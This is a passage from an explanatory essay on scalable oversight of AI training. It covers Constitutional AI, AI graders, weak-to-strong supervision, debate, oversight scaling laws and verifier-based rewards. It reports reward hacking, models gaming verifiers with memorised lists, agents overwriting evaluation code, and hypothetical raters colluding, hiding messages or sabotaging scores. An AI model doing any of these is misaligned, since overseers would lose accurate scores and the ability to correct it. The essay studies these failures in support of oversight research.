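5. The researchers train a fresh model to imitate the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage is RLHF with an AI system in the rater's place:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful request.
2. A feedback model reads the request, both answers and one principle. One principle, for example, favours what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities that the feedback model gives to the two options become the label.
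3. A reward model learns from 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm, together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
4. The assistant trains on the reward model's scores.

The labels record which answer the feedback model chose and how confident it was. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% preference for one answer corresponds to a score gap of 0.4, and a 99% preference to a gap of 4.6. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities usually ended up near 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

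Crowdworkers found the finished assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for harm. This doesn't show that the AI labels were more accurate, because the assistants trained on human labels had learned a different standard from the one used in the final test. Many of the older human labels favoured evasive answers, such as a flat refusal to discuss a subject, whereas the test instructions favoured answers that engaged with the request. The comparison does illustrate an advantage of written principles, which developers can edit to change the standard without collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

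The AI feedback did not prevent reward hacking. With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests.

### Which of the three jobs moved?

Constitutional AI took the judgement about harm out of human hands. People still compared answers for helpfulness, and crowdworkers still tested the finished models.

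The feedback model makes the judgements, but it sets only part of the standard it judges by. Researchers wrote the principles, in a way they admitted was fairly ad hoc, and they thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the list in future. However, a principle about a wise and friendly person does not specify what that person would say about, for example, euthanasia. The feedback model has to fill that in from whatever it learned about wisdom and friendliness in its training text. The vaguer the principle, the more of the standard the model sets.

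The researchers kept final authority. When the assistant became too harsh, they rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and its behaviour seemed to improve.

Bai and colleagues expected this kind of AI supervision to work for more powerful systems only if the supervisor keeps pace with the trainee's ability and stays aligned with what people intend. They also warned that automating the judgements could make them harder to see.

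### AI graders and rubrics in 2025 and 2026

According to Jain and colleagues, developers currently use human input to train AI raters and human judgements to evaluate them. For tasks without an answer key, developers can give an AI grader a rubric, a written guide to what matters in an answer and how much. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* measures how well such grading works as a training signal.

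The study had two tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. In each case, a grader built from the same model as the trainee gave the scores, while a much stronger Claude model played the part of a human expert whose time is scarce. The measure of success was

share of gap recovered = (expert's score after training − score before) / (best achievable score − score before)

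Training directly on the expert's verdicts gave the best achievable results, raising the stories' scores by 39 points on a 100-point scale and the plans' scores by 18.

| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics, revised during training | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's written feedback | 80% to 100% | 100% |

On the stories, the basic grader accounted for about 3 of the 39 points and the rubrics for about 14. Even those gains depended on the expert, who checked the trainee regularly so that the researchers could stop once the quality of its stories began to fall. Without these checks, the grader's scores would have kept rising while the stories got worse. Revising the rubric helped little after the first round, when the grader was already giving the trainee close to the maximum score.

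The fine-tuned graders did far better, and they used between a third and a twentieth as many expert judgements as direct training on the expert's verdicts. They learned from the expert's full written reasoning, and graders trained on its scores alone were much easier to fool. The result supports using AI graders to apply a small number of good judgements to a lot of training. But the expert was a model much stronger than the trainee, and there may be no such model when the trainee is the most capable system available.

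### Labels from a weaker model

The overseer in *weak-to-strong* experiments is less capable than the trainee. In the original design, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers first train a small model on a task using correct answers. The small model then labels new examples, with some mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. The larger model can become more accurate than the small one.

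A student model can outperform its teacher when it doesn't reproduce the teacher's mistakes. A capable student can ignore random mistakes in the labels, but it may learn systematic ones. For example, if the teacher always takes sarcasm literally when it labels film reviews, the student can learn to do the same.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion. Average accuracy was as follows:

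- 75.1% for the strong student before training
- 79.2% for the weak supervisor, which had already learned the task from correct answers
- 82.5% for the student after training on the supervisor's labels
- 86.3% for the same student after training on correct answers instead

The student therefore gained 3.3 of the 7.1 points that separated its supervisor from the result with correct answers, or about 46%.

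Some of this came from abilities the student already had. The student with the weak supervisor was right on 71.9% of the examples that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. It also learned things from the supervisor that the other student had not learned from correct answers. It was right on 42.2% of the examples that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct answers got wrong. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between this overlap and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

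*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. It attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and recommends a supervisor whose confidence matches how often it is right. It also advises against training the student for so long that it starts to copy the supervisor's errors.

The experiments favor the weak overseer because it had learned the task from correct answers, which may not exist for the hardest problems. The student may also behave well only where the overseer can tell good behavior from bad. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* cites earlier work in which strong models satisfied their weak overseers on prompts the overseers understood but remained misaligned on others.

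### Weak judges

A weak model might do better as a judge of other systems' arguments than as a source of labels. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judges in debates with language models. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argue both sides. The judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In some tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. In the others, everyone had the same information, and the weaker judges were only less able than the debaters.

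Debate produced more accurate verdicts than a single adviser assigned to a random side. A more demanding comparison is with a judge who answers the question without any help. When the article was hidden, debate beat that baseline for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they could just read the article. On text questions with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

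- GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed a difference that could be due to chance.
- Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate.

The second group of tasks is closer to the problem of overseeing a stronger system, where the overseer may have all the documents but still be unable to judge them. Carro and colleagues' later experiment suggests the same conclusion, since debate corrected people's judgements but not those of weaker AI models.

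Kenton and colleagues also tested a stronger model arguing for the answer it believed, as a trainee normally would. Without an opponent, it convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Training on those verdicts would reinforce the trainee's mistakes along with its correct answers. When an opponent argued back, the judges noticed many more of the mistakes but also rejected more correct answers. The researchers did not train any model on the verdicts, and the debaters' earlier training in honesty may have made the dishonest side less persuasive.

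### Weak critics

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* gives the weak model an easier job than solving the problem or giving a verdict on the answer. The strong model answers a question, the weak model suggests what might be wrong or missing, and the strong model revises its answer.

On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, the weak critic alone got 40% right and the strong model alone got 71.7%. With the critic's comments, the strong model got 75%, which is two more problems. The effect looked much bigger on a test of following instructions, where the share of tasks on which at least one of 16 attempts succeeded rose from 77.8% to 90.8%. But reused comments that had previously turned a correct answer into a wrong one still raised the share to 88.0%, so much of the gain may come from having a second try. The content of the comments mattered more on hard science questions, where ordinary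 comments raised the share from 83.8% to 90.4% and the bad ones left it at 83.3%.

The paper then turns the comments into a training method:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model comments on each one.
2. The strong model revises its answers. A comment survives only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the comment relevant.
3. The strong model trains to write, without seeing the comment, as it would have written with the comment in view.
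4. The updated model produces new answers, and the cycle starts again.

Average accuracy on the instruction test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions kept out of training, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at the best of ten checkpoints, then fell to 39.3% by the last. The 42.7% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same questions to identify the best checkpoint.

The second step limits what this shows about oversight, because it requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. That information comes from an answer key, and the weak model provides hints. For the research summary, a weak critic might produce a useful question, such as whether any of the trials stopped early, but another overseer would still have to decide whether the revised summary was right.

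### Oversight as a game

These studies compare particular models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how the chance of successful oversight changes as the trainee pulls ahead. They treated oversight as a game that either the overseer or the trainee wins, and gave each model separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale, which chess players use:

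P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((trainee's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. If the trainee is 400 points ahead in the game, the overseer's chance is about 9%.

The researchers distinguished skill in a particular game from general ability, which they measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. They assumed that a model below some level of general ability cannot play the game at all, that skill then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and that above a second level extra ability makes no difference. In noughts and crosses, for example, extra ability can't help a player who is already perfect, because two perfect players always draw.

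They fitted these lines to four games. The table's last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the trainee is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the trainee's side does | Effect of greater general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One secret killer tries to outlast five villagers | Helps both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue opposite answers before a judge | Helps the judge, hardly affects the debaters | 51.7% |
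| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a program that an auditor inspects | Helps the trainee more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plots its escape from a fictional AI company | Helps the overseer, hardly affects the trainee | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable models won more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they were better at hiding their flaws from the auditor.

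The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In a hypothetical game, each point of general ability adds one point of skill for either side, and a trainee 400 points ahead in general ability is as good at the game as its overseer. Direct oversight works 50% of the time. With one model placed halfway between them, each of the two steps has a 76% chance of success, or 58% overall. Three equal steps give 56% and four give 52%, because the smaller gaps no longer make up for the extra chances to fail.

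These percentages are not estimates of how often real oversight would fail. The trainees cheated because they were prompted to, and training might produce deception that looks different. The calculation treats the steps of a chain as independent, though a flaw that one overseer misses could carry over to the next. Engels and colleagues also assumed that debaters really oppose each other, but noted that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge. In the wargame, another language model decided what happened, so success depended more on telling a convincing story about escaping than on being able to escape. The more useful result is that the balance between the two sides depends heavily on the task, so an AI overseer that copes in one setting may be badly outmatched in another.

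### Errors that the overseer and trainee share

The main objection to AI raters is that even a very capable one may make the same mistakes as the trainee. Language models learn from similar text with similar methods, so the rater may judge the trainee's errors to be correct.

Goel and colleagues measured this by asking how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would lead them to:

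similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a trainee and a rater each answered 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

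Suppose the rater approves whatever answer it would have given itself. Out of 1,000 questions, the trainee gets 200 wrong. An independent rater would approve 40 of those wrong answers, but a rater with a similarity of 0.5 approves 120. Its verdicts are still right 80% of the time in both cases, so a simple measure of accuracy would not reveal the difference. (Goel and colleagues' full measure also takes account of which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.)

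They then tested whether similarity affects judging. Nine models graded 39 others on questions from a difficult exam in many subjects, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to agree with accurate judges. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the exam (51% against 41%).

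The problem may get worse as models improve. In a comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a correlation among models from early 2025 or before, so it may not hold for the systems of late 2026. But it gives reason to doubt that better AI raters will automatically be more independent.

### Favouritism and cooperation

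Researchers had already found that language models favour their own outputs when they act as judges, a tendency called self-preference. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Kenton and colleagues speculated that something like this happened in their debates, where two judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest.

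Common training methods make the overseer and trainee as similar as possible. Bai and colleagues took their feedback model and their assistant from the same series of models, and the graders of stories and research plans started as copies of the trainee. There are practical reasons for this, but the trainee then earns extra reward for whatever it shares with the overseer, good or bad.

Shared errors and self-preference can affect a rater that is doing its best, but a rater might also cooperate with the model it oversees by knowingly approving bad answers. Two copies of a model might have the same goals, and they could cooperate without planning in advance if each could work out what the other would do. They could also hide messages in the text that the rater has to judge. Goel and colleagues mention that similar models might cooperate better, including in schemes that their developers do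 not want, but they did not test this. Neither the weak-to-strong experiments nor the debate studies looked for such cooperation. The concern therefore rests on argument for now, but a rater that cooperated well would be hard to catch from its scores.

### Do other models or people restore independence?

Developers could take the rater from a different model family. This removes the most direct form of self-preference, but Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers also share mistakes, so switching developers is not enough. A better approach is to measure how much each candidate rater's mistakes overlap with those of the system in training, using questions with known answers, and choose a rater with little overlap.

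That choice may reduce accuracy. In the example above, an independent rater that is right only 75% of the time would approve 50 of the trainee's 200 wrong answers, compared with 120 for the related rater, which is right 80% of the time. The independent rater would also reject 200 of the 800 correct answers, compared with 80 for the related one. It could still well be safer to train on, because training can average out its wrongful rejections if they are random, while the related rater's wrongful approvals reinforce errors that the trainee already tends to make.

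A mixed panel of models, like a panel of people, is weaker when its members share blind spots. Suppose each of three raters passes 20% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, a majority passes 10.4%. If half of each rater's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, the majority passes 13.1%, and about three quarters of those answers fall in the shared blind spot. The panel still does better than a single rater, but most of the errors it misses are ones a trainee can learn to repeat. Goel and colleagues warn that growing similarity between models could undermine panels in this way, though they did not test one. If raters deliberately cooperated to pass bad answers, letting any single member veto an answer would help, because one honest rater would be enough to block it.

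Human checks offer more independence, because people do not share the trainee's architecture or training. Jain and colleagues' human raters did better than the AI on the sentences that it found hard, which would be unlikely if both had the same blind spots. Still, people and models have some weaknesses in common. Goel and colleagues point to evidence that a preference for long answers, or for options in a certain position, affects human judges as well as AI ones. They also cite research on image recognition in which models trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. So a human check tests an AI rater best on errors that people can see, and it does little about a false claim that sounds right to everyone. (A random sample of human verdicts can correct an AI rater's average score, but it does not identify which of the other verdicts are wrong.)

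The evidence favours choosing a rater from a different model family, with low measured overlap in errors and regular human checks. None of these three measures makes the errors fully independent, but they fail in somewhat different ways, so a trainee would find it harder to get something past them all.

### What greater accuracy would not settle

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI raters become clearly better than people on average. Their three reasons are arguments rather than findings from their experiment.

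One reason to keep human raters is that AI ability is uneven. An AI rater that outperforms people across a whole field may do unexpectedly badly on particular problems within it, and people may be harder to fool with inputs designed to exploit a machine's weaknesses. People are worth keeping for as long as they add something, but this reason could weaken as AI raters improve.

Another reason to involve people is that their values change, and new situations arise in which nobody has yet decided what they want. Jain and colleagues doubt that an AI system could work this out without consulting anyone. Even a developer who used Constitutional AI for everything would need people to write and revise the principles. This supports a human role in setting the standard, but doesn't show that a person has to score each answer.

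The last reason is that a sufficiently capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the scoring, and developers do not yet have good ways to detect this. People can sabotage things too, but institutions have long experience of deciding whom to trust with important decisions and guarding against abuse of that trust. Better test scores would not resolve this concern, because a rater that intended to cheat later would have good reason to do well on the test. The chain of overseers that Engels and colleagues model has the same problem at its start, because the first overseer is a system that developers already trust, and they would have to establish that trust without relying on another AI rater.

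## Can tests, proof checkers and experiments replace a judge?

Developers who cannot tell whether to trust an AI rater can instead let a physical process produce the score. They can run the trainee's code, pass its proof to a proof checker, make the compound it designed, or wait to see whether its forecast comes true. These processes have no aims of their own, so developers don't have to worry about hidden intentions in the overseer. They still have to ask whether the result measures what they wanted.

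### Four processes compared

| Process | What it measures | Time to a score | Who writes the specification | How the trainee could affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules | Usually seconds or minutes | Whoever translates the problem into formal language | Prove an easier statement than the intended one, or exploit a bug in the checker |
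| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the expected output on chosen inputs | Usually seconds or minutes | A programmer, often for some other purpose | Write code that works only on the tested inputs |
| Laboratory measurement | A physical quantity, such as how much a sample glows | Hours to weeks | The scientists who choose the quantity and the instrument | Design something that disturbs the instrument |
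| Resolved forecast | Whether a predicted event happened | Days to years | Whoever words the question and the rules for settling it | Help to bring the event about |

Training needs a great many scores, so proof checkers and tests suit it far better than laboratories or forecasts do.

A laboratory instrument also measures only one thing, though its results may look like the hardest evidence of the four. Suppose a company trains a system to design drugs, and scores each compound by how brightly a sample glows when the compound binds to a protein. Some compounds glow by themselves, so chemists run a second test to catch them. Without that test, the company would be rewarding its system for designing compounds that glow, whether or not they bind to the protein.

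A forecast needs a rule that turns the outcome into a score. One common rule, the Brier score, charges the forecaster (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event's real chance is q, the expected charge is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p = q, so an honest best guess does better on average than exaggeration or hedging. But each outcome carries little information. If the real chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% scores better than one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, and it takes about 340 resolved questions for that gap to reach two standard errors. Developers can avoid the wait by asking about past events, provided the trainee hasn't already read how they turned out. For the research summary, the outcome might be whether a later, larger trial supports its conclusion.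 That could take years, and a summary that reported the evidence faithfully would still fail if the evidence itself was misleading.

### How a test suite trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, takes its scores from a verifier, which is a mechanical check such as a test suite or a comparison with an answer key. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The verifier runs each solution on three lists and gives a reward of 1 if all three results are right and 0 otherwise. The trainee writes four solutions:

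| Solution | List 3, 1, 2 (median 2) | List 5 (median 5) | List 4, 1, 9, 7, 2 (median 4) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the middle entry without sorting | 1 | 5 | 9 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Averages all the numbers | 2 | 5 | 4.6 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Sorts, and averages the two middle entries when the length is even, but has a bug with single entries | 2 | crash | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Sorts and takes the entry in the middle position | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | +1.73 |

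The last column applies the group-relative formula to these rewards:

mean = (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25

standard deviation = √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4] ≈ 0.433

advantage of the passing solution = (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

advantage of each failing solution = (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The update makes solutions like the last one more likely and solutions like the other three less likely. The trainee learns nothing when all its solutions get the same score, so developers need tasks that it can solve some of the time.

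The passing solution is wrong, though. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. None of the three tests used a list of even length, so the verifier missed the error. The third solution would have handled that list correctly, but training makes the model less likely to produce it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) calls wrong solutions that pass the verifier "accepted errors", and rewarding them can lead to reward hacking.

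The formula also gives the most weight to rare successes. If a share s of the solutions pass, each passing solution gets an advantage of √((1 − s)/s), which is 0.58 when three out of four pass and 3.87 when only one in 16 does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of the method, because when nearly all answers to a question get the same score, the standard deviation is small and the advantages are larger. This helps when the only passing solution to a hard problem is correct. But a lone false pass gets the same advantage, and the group may contain no correct solution to compete with it.

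### What this kind of training has achieved

Yang and colleagues conclude that verifiable rewards can substantially improve reasoning in mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that most open reasoning models are now built on this method. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on long-standing open problems, each with a computer-checked proof. The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model that produced them, so nobody outside the company can tell how much verifiable rewards contributed.

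Some of the published gains also call for caution. In one study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, nearly as much as the 29.1 points from correct rewards. The effect largely disappeared on newer problems, and other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen had already seen many of the test problems. The result matters because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

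A verifier is attractive for oversight because it never reads the trainee's defense of its work, so the plausible arguments that misled the readers in Wen and colleagues' study would not work on it. A test suite runs the code, ignores the comments, and applies the same standard to the millionth solution as to the first. A language model acting as judge lacks this protection. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which such judges approved a response that consisted of a single colon. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a test for AI agents, reports a similar failure in a verifier that relied on a language model for some of its checks. During training, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to pass wrong answers.

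Mechanical checks are scarce outside mathematics and code. Yang and colleagues list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex interactions as areas that lack them, where several results may be equally good. Even short factual answers can be hard to check. Gupta and Joshi report that programs that compare an answer with a key recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions, where people can phrase the same answer in many ways. Even in mathematics, when OpenAI tried ten research-level problems that called for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

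### A proof of the wrong theorem

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect overseer. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write both the theorem and its proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel is sound, an accepted proof establishes the statement in the code. But somebody had to translate the problem into that statement, and the translation may be wrong.

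Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to measure AI provers. They found several ways for a translation to go wrong:

- It can omit a condition. One exercise concerned finite-dimensional vector spaces, but the Lean version left out "finite-dimensional".
- It can drop part of the question. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal. The Lean version kept only the inequality.
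- It can contain assumptions that contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem becomes trivial to prove.
- It can run into Lean's conventions for arithmetic. With natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

The team's automatic checks produced 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the five collections, and a computer could certify a fault for 398 of them. These counts are not error rates, because many of the versions overlap and half of the certified faults come from one collection that used axioms, which Lean accepts without proof.

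A statement that is impossible to prove wastes a training task, because every attempt scores 0. The team ran two AI provers on 20 problems with certified faults, and neither solved any, because the faulty statements could not be proved. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A statement that is too weak does more damage in training, because it rewards a proof of something easier than the problem.

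In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in the Lean Zulip discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right. The proof turned out to cover a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues treat this as an error in translating the problem into a formal statement. But in remarks that appear in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that Erdős himself had left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem followed from a known result. Even a perfect translation of what Erdős wrote would therefore have had the same flaw.

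A checked proof can also differ from the proof in the paper that people read. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. A team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. The error is probably not fatal, but readers could not rely on the Lean check to verify the paper's argument.

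Proof checkers are still useful. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A proof checker catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can easily miss. Proof checkers also leave people less to read. For OpenAI's ten earlier results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that someone checking the translation can read 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. That person still has to read the 12 statements with great care.

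### How often are coding tests wrong?

Most software has no proof of correctness, so coding tasks rely on tests, which cover a small sample of possible inputs. OpenAI audited two widely used sets of coding tasks in 2026. Both take real changes from software projects and use the tests programmers wrote for those changes to check a model's code.

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

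- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that the task description did not require. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so correct code with any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work that the description did not mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.
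- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. The faulty ones amount to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. This selection was also more likely to turn up tests that reject correct code than tests that accept wrong code, because the second kind would more often be among the tasks that the model passed.

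OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents with a human supervisor judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all tasks), while a panel of five engineers per task counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% are unsolvable.

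This time the reviewers also looked for tests that were too lenient. They disagreed most about low coverage, which lets incomplete solutions pass and is the fault that matters most in training. Engineers named it as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI agents put it at 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the 80.3% pass rate on the full set must include passes on at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be due to lenient tests, and others to lucky guesses about unclear descriptions. Models may also have memorized some of the tasks. In the February audit, every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the firm Artificial Analysis found that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's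 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Both audits covered tests used to measure models, and the tests in training sets may be better or worse. The limited evidence on training sets is not reassuring. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker searched for code that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It succeeded on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks and on at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection built for training.

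### Passing without solving

A gap in a test does no harm until the trainee finds it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where models find one. Each puzzle describes some trains and states which go east. The model has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks that each one gets the right direction.

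A model can pass this check without finding any rule by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. To detect such answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and tested the same answer again. Renaming breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars.

The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had trained on verifiable rewards, often gave lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not, never did. The models gave far more of these answers on harder puzzles, with 458 in the upper ten levels of difficulty and 40 in the lower ten. GPT-5-mini also gave more of them when it had more time to think, with none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium one and 84 at the highest. Some of the lists were written in the form of a rule, which makes the trick harder to spot by eye.

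These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of one model with the same recipe and changing only the verifier. The copy trained with the original verifier increasingly gave answers that passed the check but failed once the trains were renamed. The copy whose verifier renamed the trains before checking gave almost no such answers throughout training. This is good evidence that the verifier caused the behaviour, though only for one type of puzzle.

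Other gaps do little damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flawed programming tests gave extra reward to wrong code, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the share of false passes did not grow over 800 training steps. They conclude that training reinforces the use of a flaw only if the model can produce the flaw's trigger often enough and earn reward from it reliably enough. In one set of simple arithmetic tasks, a verifier that passed any answer containing the word "python" left the model with 0.6% true accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. One would expect this pattern from systematic errors, but it also means that the number of faulty tests is a poor guide to how much harm they will do.

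Agents in 2026 have also acted on the scoring system itself, for example by overwriting the code that evaluates them.

### Scoring the result or scoring the steps

Each of these verifiers checks only the finished product, so a trainee can get full marks when two mistakes cancel out and none when it makes a mistake on the last line. In the group-relative method, every word of an answer receives the same advantage, so the correct lines before the mistake also become less likely. An overseer that scored each step could show where the reasoning went wrong.

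In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps, using school mathematics problems. Feedback on final answers produced about as many correct answers and needed far less labelling. But sound reasoning behind those answers required either feedback on the steps or a reward model whose scores resembled it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder competition problems. They used reward models to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 78% of the time, against 72% for one trained on final results.

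That was a clear win for step scoring, but Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. Training on them has proved much riskier. Gupta and Joshi report that reward models for steps tend to reward the appearance of good reasoning. In one experiment, a model lost 43% of the reward it had gained in training when researchers reworded its answers. In another, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when such a reward model provided the main score. It is safer to rely mainly on the mechanical check and use step scores only when every solution in the group has failed. The final results give no training signal in that case, so there is less to lose by using step scores.

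Step scores cause trouble when they are learned, but they look more useful when a program can check the steps exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) built tasks from rules a computer can execute, so both results and steps could be scored exactly. Rewards for results alone stopped teaching the model anything within a few training steps. The paper acknowledges that this exactness "costs generality". A Lean proof is the extreme case, since the kernel checks every line and the result is right only if every line is. In most other work, no program can identify a good step, so a person or an AI rater has to judge it. If the steps are the trainee's private reasoning, scoring them also risks teaching it to hide what it is doing.

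### Writing, choosing and repairing the check

When a verifier gives the scores, human judgement moves to an earlier stage. Someone decided that three lists were enough to test a median function, and training applied that decision to every solution. A programmer who forgets about lists of even length spoils the rewards for the whole task, whereas a rater who misjudges one research summary spoils only one reward.

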